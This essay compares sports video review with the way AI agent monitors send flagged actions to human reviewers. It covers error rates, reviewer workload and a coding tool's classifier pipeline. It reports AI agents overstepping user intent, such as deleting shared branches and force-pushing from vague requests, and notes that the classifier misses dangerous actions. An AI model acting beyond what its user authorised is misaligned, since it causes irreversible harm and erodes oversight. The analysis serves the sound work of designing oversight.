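# What Video Review in Sport Shows About Sending AI Monitor Flags to Human Reviewers

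## How a doubtful decision reaches a second judge, in sport and in agent monitoring

In video review, sports officials use recorded footage or ball-tracking data to recheck a decision made on the field, and change it if it was wrong. American football's National Football League (NFL) introduced its first replay system in 1985. International cricket followed in 2009 and football's English Premier League in 2019. Each sport had to settle which decisions deserve a review, who may ask for one, and how sure the second judge must be before changing a decision.

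Companies that run AI agents now face a similar task. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as running commands, sending messages or changing files. Agents act too often for people to watch every step, so companies use a monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's actions and flags those that may be harmful or unauthorised. A reviewer, the counterpart of the official at the screen, then decides what happens to each flagged action.

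### Four systems in sport

Suppose an attacker goes down in the penalty area during a football match and the referee lets play continue. This is the original call. *Laws of the Game 2026/27*, from the International Football Association Board (IFAB), requires the referee always to make a call as if no video existed, and never to give "no decision" and leave the matter to the footage. Meanwhile the video assistant referee (VAR), an official in a separate room with independent access to the footage, checks the incident. A check is quick and usually interrupts no one. The VAR automatically checks every possible goal, penalty, direct red card or case of mistaken identity, so players and coaches don't need to ask. If the footage shows no "clear and obvious error" and no "serious missed incident", the VAR normally says nothing to the referee, which IFAB calls a silent check.

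If the footage points to an error of that kind, the VAR tells the referee, who alone can start a review, a full second look at the decision. The referee stops play once the ball is in a neutral area. For a matter of judgement, such as the force of a tackle, the referee watches the replay on a screen beside the pitch. For a matter of fact, such as whether a foul happened inside the penalty area, the VAR's description is usually enough. The referee then keeps the original call or overturns it. "Clear and obvious error" is football's intervention threshold, meaning how strong the evidence of error must be before a reviewer steps in. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, counted 250 trips to the screen in 1,520 Premier League matches between 2021 and 2025, about one for every six matches. Where there was an original call, the referee overturned it 95% of the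 time.

In tennis, a doubtful line call can go to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and computes where it landed. In the challenge format, when a line umpire calls a ball out, the player who hit it can ask for an electronic review. The International Tennis Federation's *2026 Rules of Tennis* allow this only on a shot that ended the point or when the player stops playing at once, and the chair umpire may refuse a request that comes late or seems unreasonable. The system's result is final, but if it cannot produce one, the original call stands. Each player may make three unsuccessful challenges per set, plus one in a tie-break, and any number of successful ones.

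The challenge format is disappearing from top-level tennis. Tennis New Zealand's *Review Official*, a guide to the officials who operate the review system, distinguishes this format from live electronic line calling, in which the system makes every call and there are no line umpires on court. AFP's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025) reports that Wimbledon joined the Australian and US Opens in dropping line judges in 2025, leaving the French Open as the only major that still used them.

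Cricket combines a second human judge with a machine's measurements. A batter is out leg before wicket (lbw) when the batter's body blocks a ball that would have hit the stumps, the three wooden posts behind. If the on-field umpire rejects an lbw appeal, the fielding captain has 15 seconds to request a review by making a T with the forearms, under the ECB's *Decision Review System* (2026), the England and Wales Cricket Board's rules for domestic matches. A third umpire, who has the replays, first confirms that the delivery was legal and that the ball did not touch the bat. Ball-tracking software then shows where the ball bounced, where it struck the batter and whether it would have hit the stumps.

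That last item is a prediction, and in marginal cases the rules let the umpire's original decision stand, which is known as "umpire's call". The tracking must show the centre of the ball hitting the target area to change "not out" to "out", and the ball missing altogether to change "out" to "not out" on this point. A ball predicted only to clip the stumps can therefore be out or not out, depending on what the umpire first decided. In *Umpire's Call explained*, an article on Cricket Australia's website, Anil Kumble, head of the cricket committee at the International Cricket Council (ICC), says the rule exists because the system is meant to correct clear errors while keeping the umpire as the decision-maker, and because the tracking involves some prediction.

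The third umpire may not answer in likelihoods or probabilities. Without a high degree of confidence, the third umpire must answer "inconclusive", and the original call stands. The on-field umpire announces the outcome. In most English domestic matches a team may make one unsuccessful request per innings, and an lbw review that fails only because of umpire's call does not count towards that limit. The on-field umpires can also start a review themselves, for example when they doubt whether a batter was run out. The ICC's *Decision Review System (DRS) and Third Umpire Protocol* prescribes the same basic steps for men's Test matches. The ICC still revises the details. In June 2025 it redrew the target area to follow the actual outline of the stumps and bails.

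In the NFL, staff in New York do much of the work of reviewing officials' rulings. All scoring plays and turnovers are reviewed automatically, while some other plays need a challenge from a coach. According to *Inside Art McNally GameDay Central*, the league's description of its replay centre, a replay assistant in New York, who watches a single game, confirms the ruling with the replay official in the stadium and alerts one of three decision makers. Each decision maker covers up to four games at a time. Both groups go through the camera angles at the same time. If they see reason to change the ruling, an operator brings a tablet onto the field so the referee can watch up to four synchronised angles. They confer and decide jointly, and they need clear and obvious video evidence to overturn the ruling. In 2024 the average review lasted 1 minute and 25 seconds.

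### One agent action from start to finish

A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on software. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the AI company's log of agents that went further than their users intended.

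A monitor that reads the user's request and the agent's command has several reasons to flag this deletion. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The flag goes to a reviewer with the record of the session, and the reviewer decides whether the request covers what the agent tried to do. If it does, the deletion goes ahead, or stands if it has already happened. If it does not, the reviewer needs the power to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, recommends giving reviewers authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and roll back staged actions. An action that the monitor does not flag goes through without any person seeing it, much as most football incidents end in a silent check.

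At the largest AI companies, people review only a tiny share of flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 session transcripts a week, and after automated filtering, staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions were sent for review.

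### What counts as the original call

The table sets the roles side by side.

| | Football (VAR) | Tennis (challenge format) | Cricket (DRS) | NFL replay | Agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original call | Referee | Line or chair umpire | On-field umpire | Officials on the field | The agent's choice to act, or the monitor's flag |
| What starts the second look | Automatic check by the VAR | Player's challenge | Player's request or umpire's doubt | Automatic for some plays, coach's challenge for others | The monitor's flag |
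| Who looks again | VAR, then often the referee | Ball-tracking system | Third umpire, with ball tracking | Stadium and New York staff, then the referee | Reviewer |
| Who settles it | Referee | The system's result | On-field umpire, on the third umpire's advice | Referee and replay staff jointly | Reviewer |
| If the evidence is unclear | Original call stands | Original call stands | Original call stands | Original call stands | Depends on which original call the company adopts |

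The first row is the awkward one, because an agent's session has no neutral official to make the original call. Two things could count as that call. One is the agent's choice to act. The agent in effect ruled that deleting the shared branches fell within its instructions, and the monitor, like a VAR, checked that ruling and passed it on. The fit is imperfect because the agent is also the player and has a task to finish, whereas a referee should have no stake in the result. The other is the monitor's flag. The monitor is then the official who calls the foul, and the reviewer is the second judge who upholds or overturns it.

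In all four sports, the original call stands when the evidence is unclear, so it matters whether the agent's decision or the monitor's flag counts as the original call. A reviewer who cannot decide lets the deletion through if the original call is the agent's decision, but leaves it blocked if the original call is the flag.

Both readings are useful, but for different lessons. The agent's choice to act is the relevant decision for sports evidence on how certain a second judge should be before stepping in and whether play should stop in the meantime, because both are about when to interfere with work in progress. It is also the relevant decision for evidence on how officials change their calls once someone can overrule them. The monitor's flag is the relevant decision for evidence on which decisions a machine can settle alone. It is also relevant where a person judges a machine's verdict,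 which covers evidence on what a reviewer should see first, how well reviewers cope with many cases, and whether different reviewers decide alike.

### Error rates in an example deployment

Monitors make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. A hypothetical company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful) is 0.01%. The company's monitor flags 0.4% of harmless actions (its false positive rate) and misses 17% of harmful ones (its false negative rate). A person spends three minutes reviewing each flag.

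| Actions per day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 17 | about 800 | about 817 |
| Not flagged | about 3 | about 199,180 | about 199,183 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that mark something harmful. With base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *m*, it is

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *b*)]

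which comes to 17 out of 817 here, or 2%. At three minutes each, 817 flags take about 41 hours, which is a full day's work for five people. A reviewer who works through the queue at that pace meets a harmful action about once every two and a half hours.

The monitor's precision is low mostly because so few actions are harmful. If 200 of the day's actions were harmful instead of 20, the same monitor would reach a precision of about 17%. For half of the flags to be true with only 20, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 12,000 harmless actions without missing more harmful ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point with a rounder example, in which a false positive rate of 1% yields 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. It also warns against judging a monitor by its overall accuracy. The monitor in the example deployment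 classifies about 99.6% of actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

The volume, the count of harmful actions and the three minutes in this illustration are assumptions. Anthropic measured the two error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated classifier stands in for the user's approval. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% comes from only 52 dangerous ones, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

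### Where the comparison is weak

Harmful agent actions are far rarer than refereeing errors. Walker and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Spitz and colleagues of 2,195 VAR matches in thirteen countries. The VARs made 9,732 checks, which led to 795 reviews, and the share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%. These figures describe the clearer cases, because Spitz and colleagues left out "grey zone" incidents, on which expert referees disagreed. Roughly 8% of the original calls were wrong, about 800 times the 0.01% of actions that are harmful in the example deployment. A VAR therefore has good reason to expect an error every few matches, while a reviewer of agents sees dozens of harmless actions for each harmful one.

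The number of cases differs just as much. The matches in that study had between four and five checks each. At that rate, a Premier League season of 380 matches would have about 1,700 checks. The example company's reviewers would receive nearly half that many flags every day.

Replaying what an agent did doesn't settle whether the user authorised it. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent took this to cover a force-push, a command that can overwrite shared history. Whether it did depends on what the user meant. Fouls and handballs in football are a better guide to such questions than line calls in tennis, because officials can agree on what the footage shows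 and still disagree about the decision. A reviewer of agents can also ask the user, an option that a referee lacks.

The sports also have two sides, and each wants to catch the errors that hurt it. Tennis and cricket use this by letting players request a review. In agent monitoring, a user whose agent is blocked may well complain, but there is often nobody to challenge the monitor when it misses a harmful action. Evidence from challenge systems is therefore more relevant to false flags than to missed harm.

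No published study appears to have tested whether practices that work in sports review also work for reviewing agents. The closest is *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), which studies the Automated Ball-Strike System. This system uses ball tracking to decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, a defined space above home plate. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans and attended games, treating sport as a small legal system in which to observe how technology enforces rules. Major League Baseball needed seven years to work out how to automate a rule that its rulebook defines clearly, and the zone the system enforced in 2025 still differed from the one in the rulebook. A company that tries to define "unauthorised" should probably expect at least as much trouble, though Wang and colleagues did not study agents. *When the Strike Zone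 Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) also covers only baseball, examining umpires' judgement and players' decisions to challenge calls. Lessons from sport therefore rest on analogy unless someone has measured the same effect on agents.

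## Choosing which cases a machine settles and which reach a person

Most sports that use video review let machines settle questions of position, such as whether a tennis ball landed in or a football crossed the goal line, and leave questions of judgement, such as whether a tackle was a foul, to people. Offside in football needs both, because cameras and drawn lines show where the players stood, but officials decide whether a player in an offside position interfered with an opponent.

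Questions of position suit a machine because they have one right answer and cameras can measure it better than the human eye. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared umpires' calls with Hawk-Eye's readings in 109 men's singles matches from before players could challenge calls. Umpires were wrong on only 0.61% of all bounces, but on 13.9% of those within 100 mm of a line and 32.9% of those within 20 mm. Hawk-Eye combines the pictures from six to ten cameras into a three-dimensional path, with an average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide.

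Fouls offer no comparable measurement, as the "grey zone" incidents in the VAR research show.

For some fouls, the NFL lets replay staff advise on specific facts and leaves everything else to the officials on the field. Under the 2025 version of its *Replay Assistance Rule*, replay staff may advise on a roughing-the-passer call only about whether the hit landed on the passer's head or neck area. On a call of intentional grounding, an illegal throw to nobody, they may advise only on where the passer stood or where the ball came down.

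A league that can measure something may still choose not to automate it. Korea's top baseball league has used a machine to call every ball and strike since 2024. Major League Baseball adopted similar technology in 2026, but umpires still make the calls and players can challenge them. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* notes that the league chose this system partly because challenges preserve some of the gamesmanship between players and umpires.

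### How accurate the machines are

Hawk-Eye's average error of 3.6 mm could reverse a call when the ball lands within that distance of a line. In Almog and colleagues' full set of 698 matches, 0.7% of bounces fell within 20 mm of a line. If those bounces were spread evenly across that band, about one per match landed within 3.6 mm. Under tennis rules, Hawk-Eye's result is still final. Almog and colleagues also treat its readings as correct, so a few of the mistakes they attribute to umpires may be Hawk-Eye's.

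Offside is harder to measure, because someone has to identify the moment of the kick as well as the players' positions. In a test presented in 2022, Pooya Soltani of the University of Bath filmed a player receiving a pass while motion-capture cameras recorded the actual positions of the ball and players. People who watched the clips placed the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average. An attacker running at 7 metres per second covers about 90 centimetres in that time, so a late frame can make an onside player look offside. Viewers did better with guiding lines in the picture. The test shows that one human step can introduce far more error than the cameras do, but the viewers picked the frame by eye, so the 132-millisecond figure doesn't apply to the semi-automated offside systems now in use.

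Soltani suggested thicker lines on the screen to represent the zone of uncertainty. The Premier League uses thicker lines, and the Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *FSA x ProRef Meeting at Premier League HQ 26th October 2026* (2026) reports that league staff told supporters no other competition does. The stated aim is to avoid "toenail offsides". In effect, the league has decided not to disallow goals for offsides measured below a certain margin, much as cricket's umpire's call keeps the original decision when the ball would only clip the stumps.

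People also have to define exactly what a machine will measure before it can be used to settle calls. The traditional rulebook describes baseball's strike zone as a three-dimensional space that depends on how the batter stands. MLB's automated strike zone is instead a flat rectangle at the midpoint of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its bottom at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%.

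In agent monitoring, even a question that looks purely factual, such as whether a command sent data outside the company, depends on which destinations someone has listed as internal. Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the current code repository by default, and Anthropic lets users add their own domains, storage and internal services. If the list is wrong, the classifier can interpret the command correctly and still give the wrong answer.

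### Who or what starts a review

Football's VAR checks incidents automatically, which catches errors that neither team notices. This requires an official to watch every match, and football limits the work by checking only four kinds of incident. About 92% of the checks in the thirteen-country study ended without a review.

Tennis, cricket, the NFL and baseball give teams or players a limited number of challenges. The people most affected by the calls then look for the errors. Officials spend time only on disputed calls, and errors that nobody disputes go uncorrected.

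The NFL also lets replay officials correct clear errors without being asked, a process it calls replay assist. It began in 2021 with a few situations and now covers more, such as the spot of the ball, whether a receiver completed a catch, and whether a player or loose ball touched a boundary line. The evidence must be clear, obvious and quickly available, and officials can generally step in only until the play clock, which limits the time between plays, reaches 20 seconds. The NFL introduced replay assist to reduce stoppages and make some challenges unnecessary.

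A coach who throws the challenge flag before the replay assist staff have decided turns the matter into a formal challenge and risks losing that challenge, so the league advises coaches to wait until the time for assistance has passed. A company that lets users appeal when a monitor blocks their agent could likewise finish an automatic recheck before taking appeals, so that nobody uses an appeal or a reviewer's time on a mistake the recheck would have fixed.

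Like the VAR, most agent monitors check every action of certain kinds. Letting users appeal as well could help when the dispute is about what the user wanted, because the user knows that best.

### Baseball's first season of challenges

Baseball has the fullest recent figures on challenges. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call immediately, and an automated system then settles it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team that enters an extra inning with none left receives one more.

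Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 54% of them (Associated Press, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, 2026). Catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers, who seldom challenged, 40%. Teams challenged more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and batters won a larger share of their challenges (Associated Press, *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall*, 2026).

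These success rates cover only the calls that players chose to dispute. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* counted 146,725 calls on which the affected team still had a challenge, and players challenged 5% of them. They also left many clear errors unchallenged. When the umpire was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Players decide without seeing the tracking data, and a player who didn't challenge an error may have missed it or been saving the challenge for later.

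### Why a limited stock makes challengers selective

A failed challenge costs a team the chance to correct a later call. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, turned this into a rule. Let *q* be the probability that the challenge succeeds, *G* the runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and *L* the runs it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worth making when

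*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

which is the same as saying that *q* must be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Two calls from 2026 show how much the confidence needed to justify a challenge can vary. Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base and two outs, ending the inning. Tracking data placed the pitch outside the zone, but he did not challenge. A successful challenge would have gained his team 0.782 runs and a failed one would have lost about 0.090, so he needed only a 10.3% chance of being right. Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat with nobody on base, and won. His successful challenge gained 0.032 runs, and a failed one would have lost 0.085, so he should have been at least 72.6% sure.

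The required confidence also depends on how many challenges remain and how much of the game is left. With no outs in the first inning and 0.10 runs at stake, a home batter needs to be about 47% sure with two challenges left and 61% sure with one. As the game goes on, fewer calls remain to save a challenge for, so *L* falls.

Players' behaviour fits parts of this. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to June, teams that still had both challenges won 60% of their first-inning challenges and 36% of their ninth-inning ones. They were evidently willing to gamble once a saved challenge had little use. Success was also lower than average, at 46.5%, in the situations where the game could swing most. The number of challenges left had less influence than one would expect from the rule. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*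 compared calls that seemed about equally likely to be overturned and found that teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two, except when an overturn already looked likely.

Players were generally too cautious about challenging calls. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built their policy on games from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later ones. The policy made 6.14 challenges per game, compared with the players' 4.59, and won 43.8% of them, compared with 54.7% for the players. It still recovered 18.5% more value (0.536 runs per game against 0.452) because it won slightly more challenges in total and the calls it overturned mattered more. These gains are modelled on the sequence of pitches that actually occurred, although a corrected call would have changed what followed.

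A challenger who knew exactly where every pitch went would have recovered 1.347 runs per game. The players recovered about a third of that, and even the better policy recovered only about 40%. Tennis players very rarely use up their challenges, according to Almog and colleagues, and in an earlier sample they disputed only about 2.6% of points.

A similar calculation applies to agent monitoring, where reviewers' time is limited. However, a baseball team keeps a successful challenge, whereas a reviewer spends three minutes on a flag whether it is true or false. A flag is therefore worth reviewing when the probability that the action is harmful, multiplied by the harm a review would prevent, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. An action that could destroy a production database may deserve review even if the chance of harm is one in a thousand, while a messy but reversible file change may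 not deserve it even if the chance is one in two.

The baseball result is also a reason not to judge a review queue by its precision, the monitor's equivalent of a challenger's success rate. A company can raise precision by sending people only the most obvious cases. The queue would then look efficient while more of the serious harm went through.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code on several plans, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode applies a series of checks, from those that take the least computation to those that take the most, and most actions never reach the last one.

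Auto mode first applies fixed rules, which allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, and any specific commands the user has chosen to allow. When it starts, auto mode suspends known user rules that are too broad, such as blanket permission to run shell commands, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the later checks. Next, it allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder, since people can inspect and reverse those changes through version control.

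Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

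This order follows advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. Fixed rules are simple, but they cover little of what developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. An automated classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labelling suggested that even this was too high. A permission rule can match a command, a file path or a web domain, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because it cannot inspect a file's contents.

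Anthropic tested the classifier on real commands from its own staff, real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data. The last three rows of the table apply the results for real actions to the example deployment of 200,000 actions a day.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
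| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Flags per day in the example deployment | about 17,000 | about 817 |
| Harmful actions among those flags | about 19 | about 17 |
| Hours of human review per day | about 850 | about 41 |

The reasoning check cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast filter had flagged, but it also cleared about one in nine of the dangerous ones. This raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 real cases, that is five or six more misses, so the size of the increase is uncertain, although the miss rate also rose in the larger synthetic test.

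If the example company sent the fast filter's flags straight to people, it would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers instead of about five. They would find roughly two more harmful actions a day, and each extra find would take about 390 hours of review. That could be worthwhile if a typical harmful action destroyed a production system, but clearly not if the damage took an afternoon to repair. The calculation also depends on reviewers still recognising a harmful action when they see only one in every 900 flags.

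### Where auto mode's mistakes fall

Most of the 17% of misses are errors of judgement, in which the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated a user's approval of one command as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed the benefits.

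The lower miss rate on data leaks, 5.7%, is consistent with this. Whether a command sends a password file to an unknown server is close to a question of position, because the answer rarely depends on what the user wanted. The comparison is only suggestive, since the leaks were synthetic and may have been easier to spot for other reasons.

The sports would send such consent questions to a person, but auto mode mostly does not. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. The user is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is present, the session ends instead. The consent errors are among the actions that the classifier wrongly allows, and those go ahead without anyone reviewing them.

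A company could divide cases more as the sports do by having the classifier judge separately what an action would do and whether the user agreed to it. Harmless actions would go ahead. Dangerous actions that the user plainly did not request would stay blocked. A person would review dangerous actions for which the evidence of consent is thin, and that person could often be the user, who can settle the matter in one reply. Anthropic's published figures do not show how many actions would fall into that last group, and the idea would fail if the group included most of the 17,000.

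It would also fail if people judged consent no better than the classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. In manual review, users approve commands one after another, most of them harmless. A person who sees only a few doubtful cases a day, each with a specific question about consent, has a different task and may well do better.

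## Setting how strong the evidence must be before anyone steps in

Reviewers often remain unsure after a second look at a doubtful decision. Football, cricket and the NFL all tell them to leave the original call alone unless the evidence against it is strong. The sports define "strong" differently, and the definition affects how many calls change. Companies must also decide how strong the evidence must be before a reviewer steps in on an AI agent, but the consequences of stepping in wrongly or failing to step in are different from those in sport. Under plausible estimates of those consequences, the best threshold is much lower than the ones these sports use.

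### The wording of the standards

In its handbook for football's live VAR trials, *Video Assistant Referees (VARs)* (2017), IFAB told officials to ask "was the decision clearly wrong?" instead of "was the decision correct?" IFAB did not aim for 100% accuracy because it did not want long stoppages to destroy the flow of the game. A VAR who would have given a penalty, but can see why the referee did not, should therefore stay silent. IFAB's current *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* keeps this approach.

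In the 2024/25 season the Premier League named this principle "Referee's Call". Under the league's *What VAR cannot do / Threshold for intervention* (2024), the referee's call stands unless the VAR believes, on the footage readily available, that it is a clear and obvious error. The league wants a "higher threshold" for matters of judgement and tells VARs to take into account "what football expects", which is little help with a borderline tackle.

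The Premier League's *VAR*, a short explainer on "clear and obvious", describes a more practical test. The referee tells the VAR what they saw, and the VAR can recommend a change if the footage does not match. Suppose a referee turns down a penalty, thinking the defender played the ball, and the replay shows that the defender never touched it. The VAR can step in because the decision rested on a factual mistake. If the referee described the contact accurately but thought it too slight for a foul, the VAR has much less reason to step in.

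A reviewer of agents could try something similar by comparing the agent's stated reason for an action with the record of the session. If an agent deletes shared branches and says "the user asked for all branches to go", the reviewer can check whether the user mentioned only old ones. One weakness of this analogy is that an agent's stated reason may not be what led it to act.

In the early days of VAR in England, officials would let a call stand if at least 20% of them thought it was correct, according to Refsplaining's *What training do video assistant referees receive?*, an insider's account. Changing a call meant more than 80% had to think it was wrong. They have since raised the bar for intervening slightly, because people in the game wanted fewer interventions. Unlike "clear and obvious", the 20% rule is easy to test after a match by showing the clip to a group of referees, much as the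 Premier League's Key Match Incidents Panel votes on decisions. During the match, though, the VAR has to guess how colleagues would vote.

The NFL originally required "indisputable visual evidence" to reverse a call. *NFL Instant Replay*, a law review article from when that replay system was new, calls this rule crucial because it protects officials' credibility and prevents fickle reversals. The league later changed the wording to "clear and obvious". After a disputed reversal led people to ask whether the standard had changed, a league spokesman said it had not (NBC Sports, *NFL: There's been no change to the replay standard*). The NCAA's *Instant Replay Coaches Manual* (2024) still required "indisputable video evidence" in college football.

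The person who applies a standard can matter more than its wording. In 2014 the NFL's head of officiating, Dean Blandino, took a larger part in replay decisions and applied the existing criteria strictly. Coaches won just under 40% of their challenges that season, down from 52.2% the season before, according to Football Zebras' *Replay reversals don't come easy* (2015). Coaches may also have challenged different kinds of plays that year, but Football Zebras attributes the fall largely to Blandino. A company that tells its reviewers to block only "clearly unauthorised" actions should expect the same problem, because two managers could enforce those words very differently.

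Football largely drops the threshold for matters of fact. UEFA, European football's governing body, instructs VARs in *Factual decisions* to step in whenever the footage settles a question such as whether the ball went out of play. A goal is disallowed even when the offside is only a few centimetres and not obvious to anyone in the stadium. UEFA tries to show by example what "clear and obvious" means for matters of judgement. Its public library contains more than 150 situations with videos and explanations, according to Foot Africa's *UEFA issues new guidelines for VAR use*.

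### Cricket puts the margin in numbers

Umpire's call is cricket's counterpart to Referee's Call, but it uses measurements to define marginal cases. According to *Umpire's Call explained*, under the rules as of March 2022, a case was marginal if between 1% and 50% of the ball was inside the relevant zone. This range applied both to where the ball struck the batter and to its predicted path into the stumps.

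There is no such margin for where the ball bounced. According to the article, the cameras can locate the bounce with a high degree of certainty, so no prediction is needed. The Australian batter Alex Carey had an "out" decision overturned because slightly more than half of the ball had landed outside the line of the stumps.

The margin grows when the prediction is less reliable. If the ball hits the batter 300 cm or more from the stumps, the umpire's decision stands. Aaron Finch, another Australian batter, was 290 cm away when a ball hit him, so the tracking result counted. If he had been 10 cm further forward, it would have been umpire's call. A similar exception applies when the batter is more than 250 cm away and the ball travels no more than 40 cm between bouncing and hitting the batter, because the cameras then record too little of its path for a reliable prediction.

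Companies could apply this idea to AI monitors. A monitor that has checked thousands of file deletions probably estimates their risk better than the risk of a tool that has appeared in its data only twice, so the same score should carry less weight for the rarer tool.

Some members of the cricket committee at the Marylebone Cricket Club (MCC), which maintains the laws of the game, wanted to abolish umpire's call. According to *'Umpire's Call' in focus as part of laws debate*, they found it confusing that the result of a review depended on the umpire's first decision, and they wanted reviews to disregard it. Supporters replied that umpire's call preserves a human element and the traditional benefit of the doubt.

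The argument for deferring to the original decision depends on whether that decision contains information the replay lacks. An umpire watched the ball from close by, so the first decision may be useful evidence when the tracking is uncertain. An agent's decision to act is weaker evidence that the user allowed the action, because an agent that has misread a request will usually go ahead just as one that understood it would.

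### How many errors VAR corrects under its standard

*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of football's threshold, covering 2,195 matches from the 2016/17 and 2017/18 seasons. The VARs made 9,732 checks, which took a median of 22 seconds. Of the 795 reviews, the 534 in which the referee went to the screen took a median of 62 seconds, and the 261 that relied on the VAR's information alone took a median of 15 seconds.

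VAR raised the share of correct decisions from 92.1% to 98.3%, a net reduction in errors of nearly four in five. An earlier analysis of 804 matches, summarised in *Implementation of the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) as a Career Change-Event*, found a similar rise, from 93% to 98.9%. In that analysis, there was about one clear and obvious error in every three matches, and 68.8% of matches had no review.

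These results are good evidence that VAR corrects errors that experts recognise as errors, but much weaker evidence about whether the threshold is in the right place. Spitz and colleagues left out "grey zone" decisions, where the exact threshold matters most. A VAR who intervened in every arguable handball and one who never did could have had the same accuracy in this study. *When technology meets judgment* points out that it is hard to define a single correct decision where the laws offer few objective reference points.

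Walker and colleagues add that the data may be out of date, since the protocol has changed repeatedly, and that decisions can still be contentious even when a panel of only five to ten referees agreed on them. IFAB, whose protocol was being tested, helped fund the research.

A company testing its own reviewers could easily make the same omission. If it scores them only on actions its experts agree about, it will learn whether they recognise clear cases but not whether they use a sensible threshold for doubtful ones.

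### The NFL's year of reviewing pass interference

Pass interference is illegal contact that hinders an opponent's chance to catch the ball. Officials missed a blatant example late in a playoff game in January 2019, and the New Orleans Saints then lost the game and a place in the Super Bowl. Two months later, 31 of the NFL's 32 owners voted to make pass interference reviewable for a one-year trial.

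The NFL (2019) kept its usual requirement of clear and obvious visual evidence. But the rules count contact as interference only if it "significantly hinders" the opponent, so to change a call, the replay had to show clearly and obviously that the contact was, or was not, significant. Ben Austro, the editor of Football Zebras, compared the two requirements to "two gears that don't mesh" in The Ringer's *The NFL's New Pass Interference Rule Fixed Nothing and Broke Everything* (2019). Mark Murphy, president of the Green Bay Packers, similarly complained in Armstrong's *Packers' Mark Murphy* (2020) that both the decision on the field and the standard for reviewing it were subjective.

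Coaches' success varied widely during the season. The Ringer's figures cover the first ten weeks, and subtracting them from Armstrong's season totals gives the figures for the remaining weeks.

| Part of the 2019 season | Coaches' challenges | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| Weeks 4–10 | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Weeks 11–17 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Whole season | 81 | 13 | 16% |

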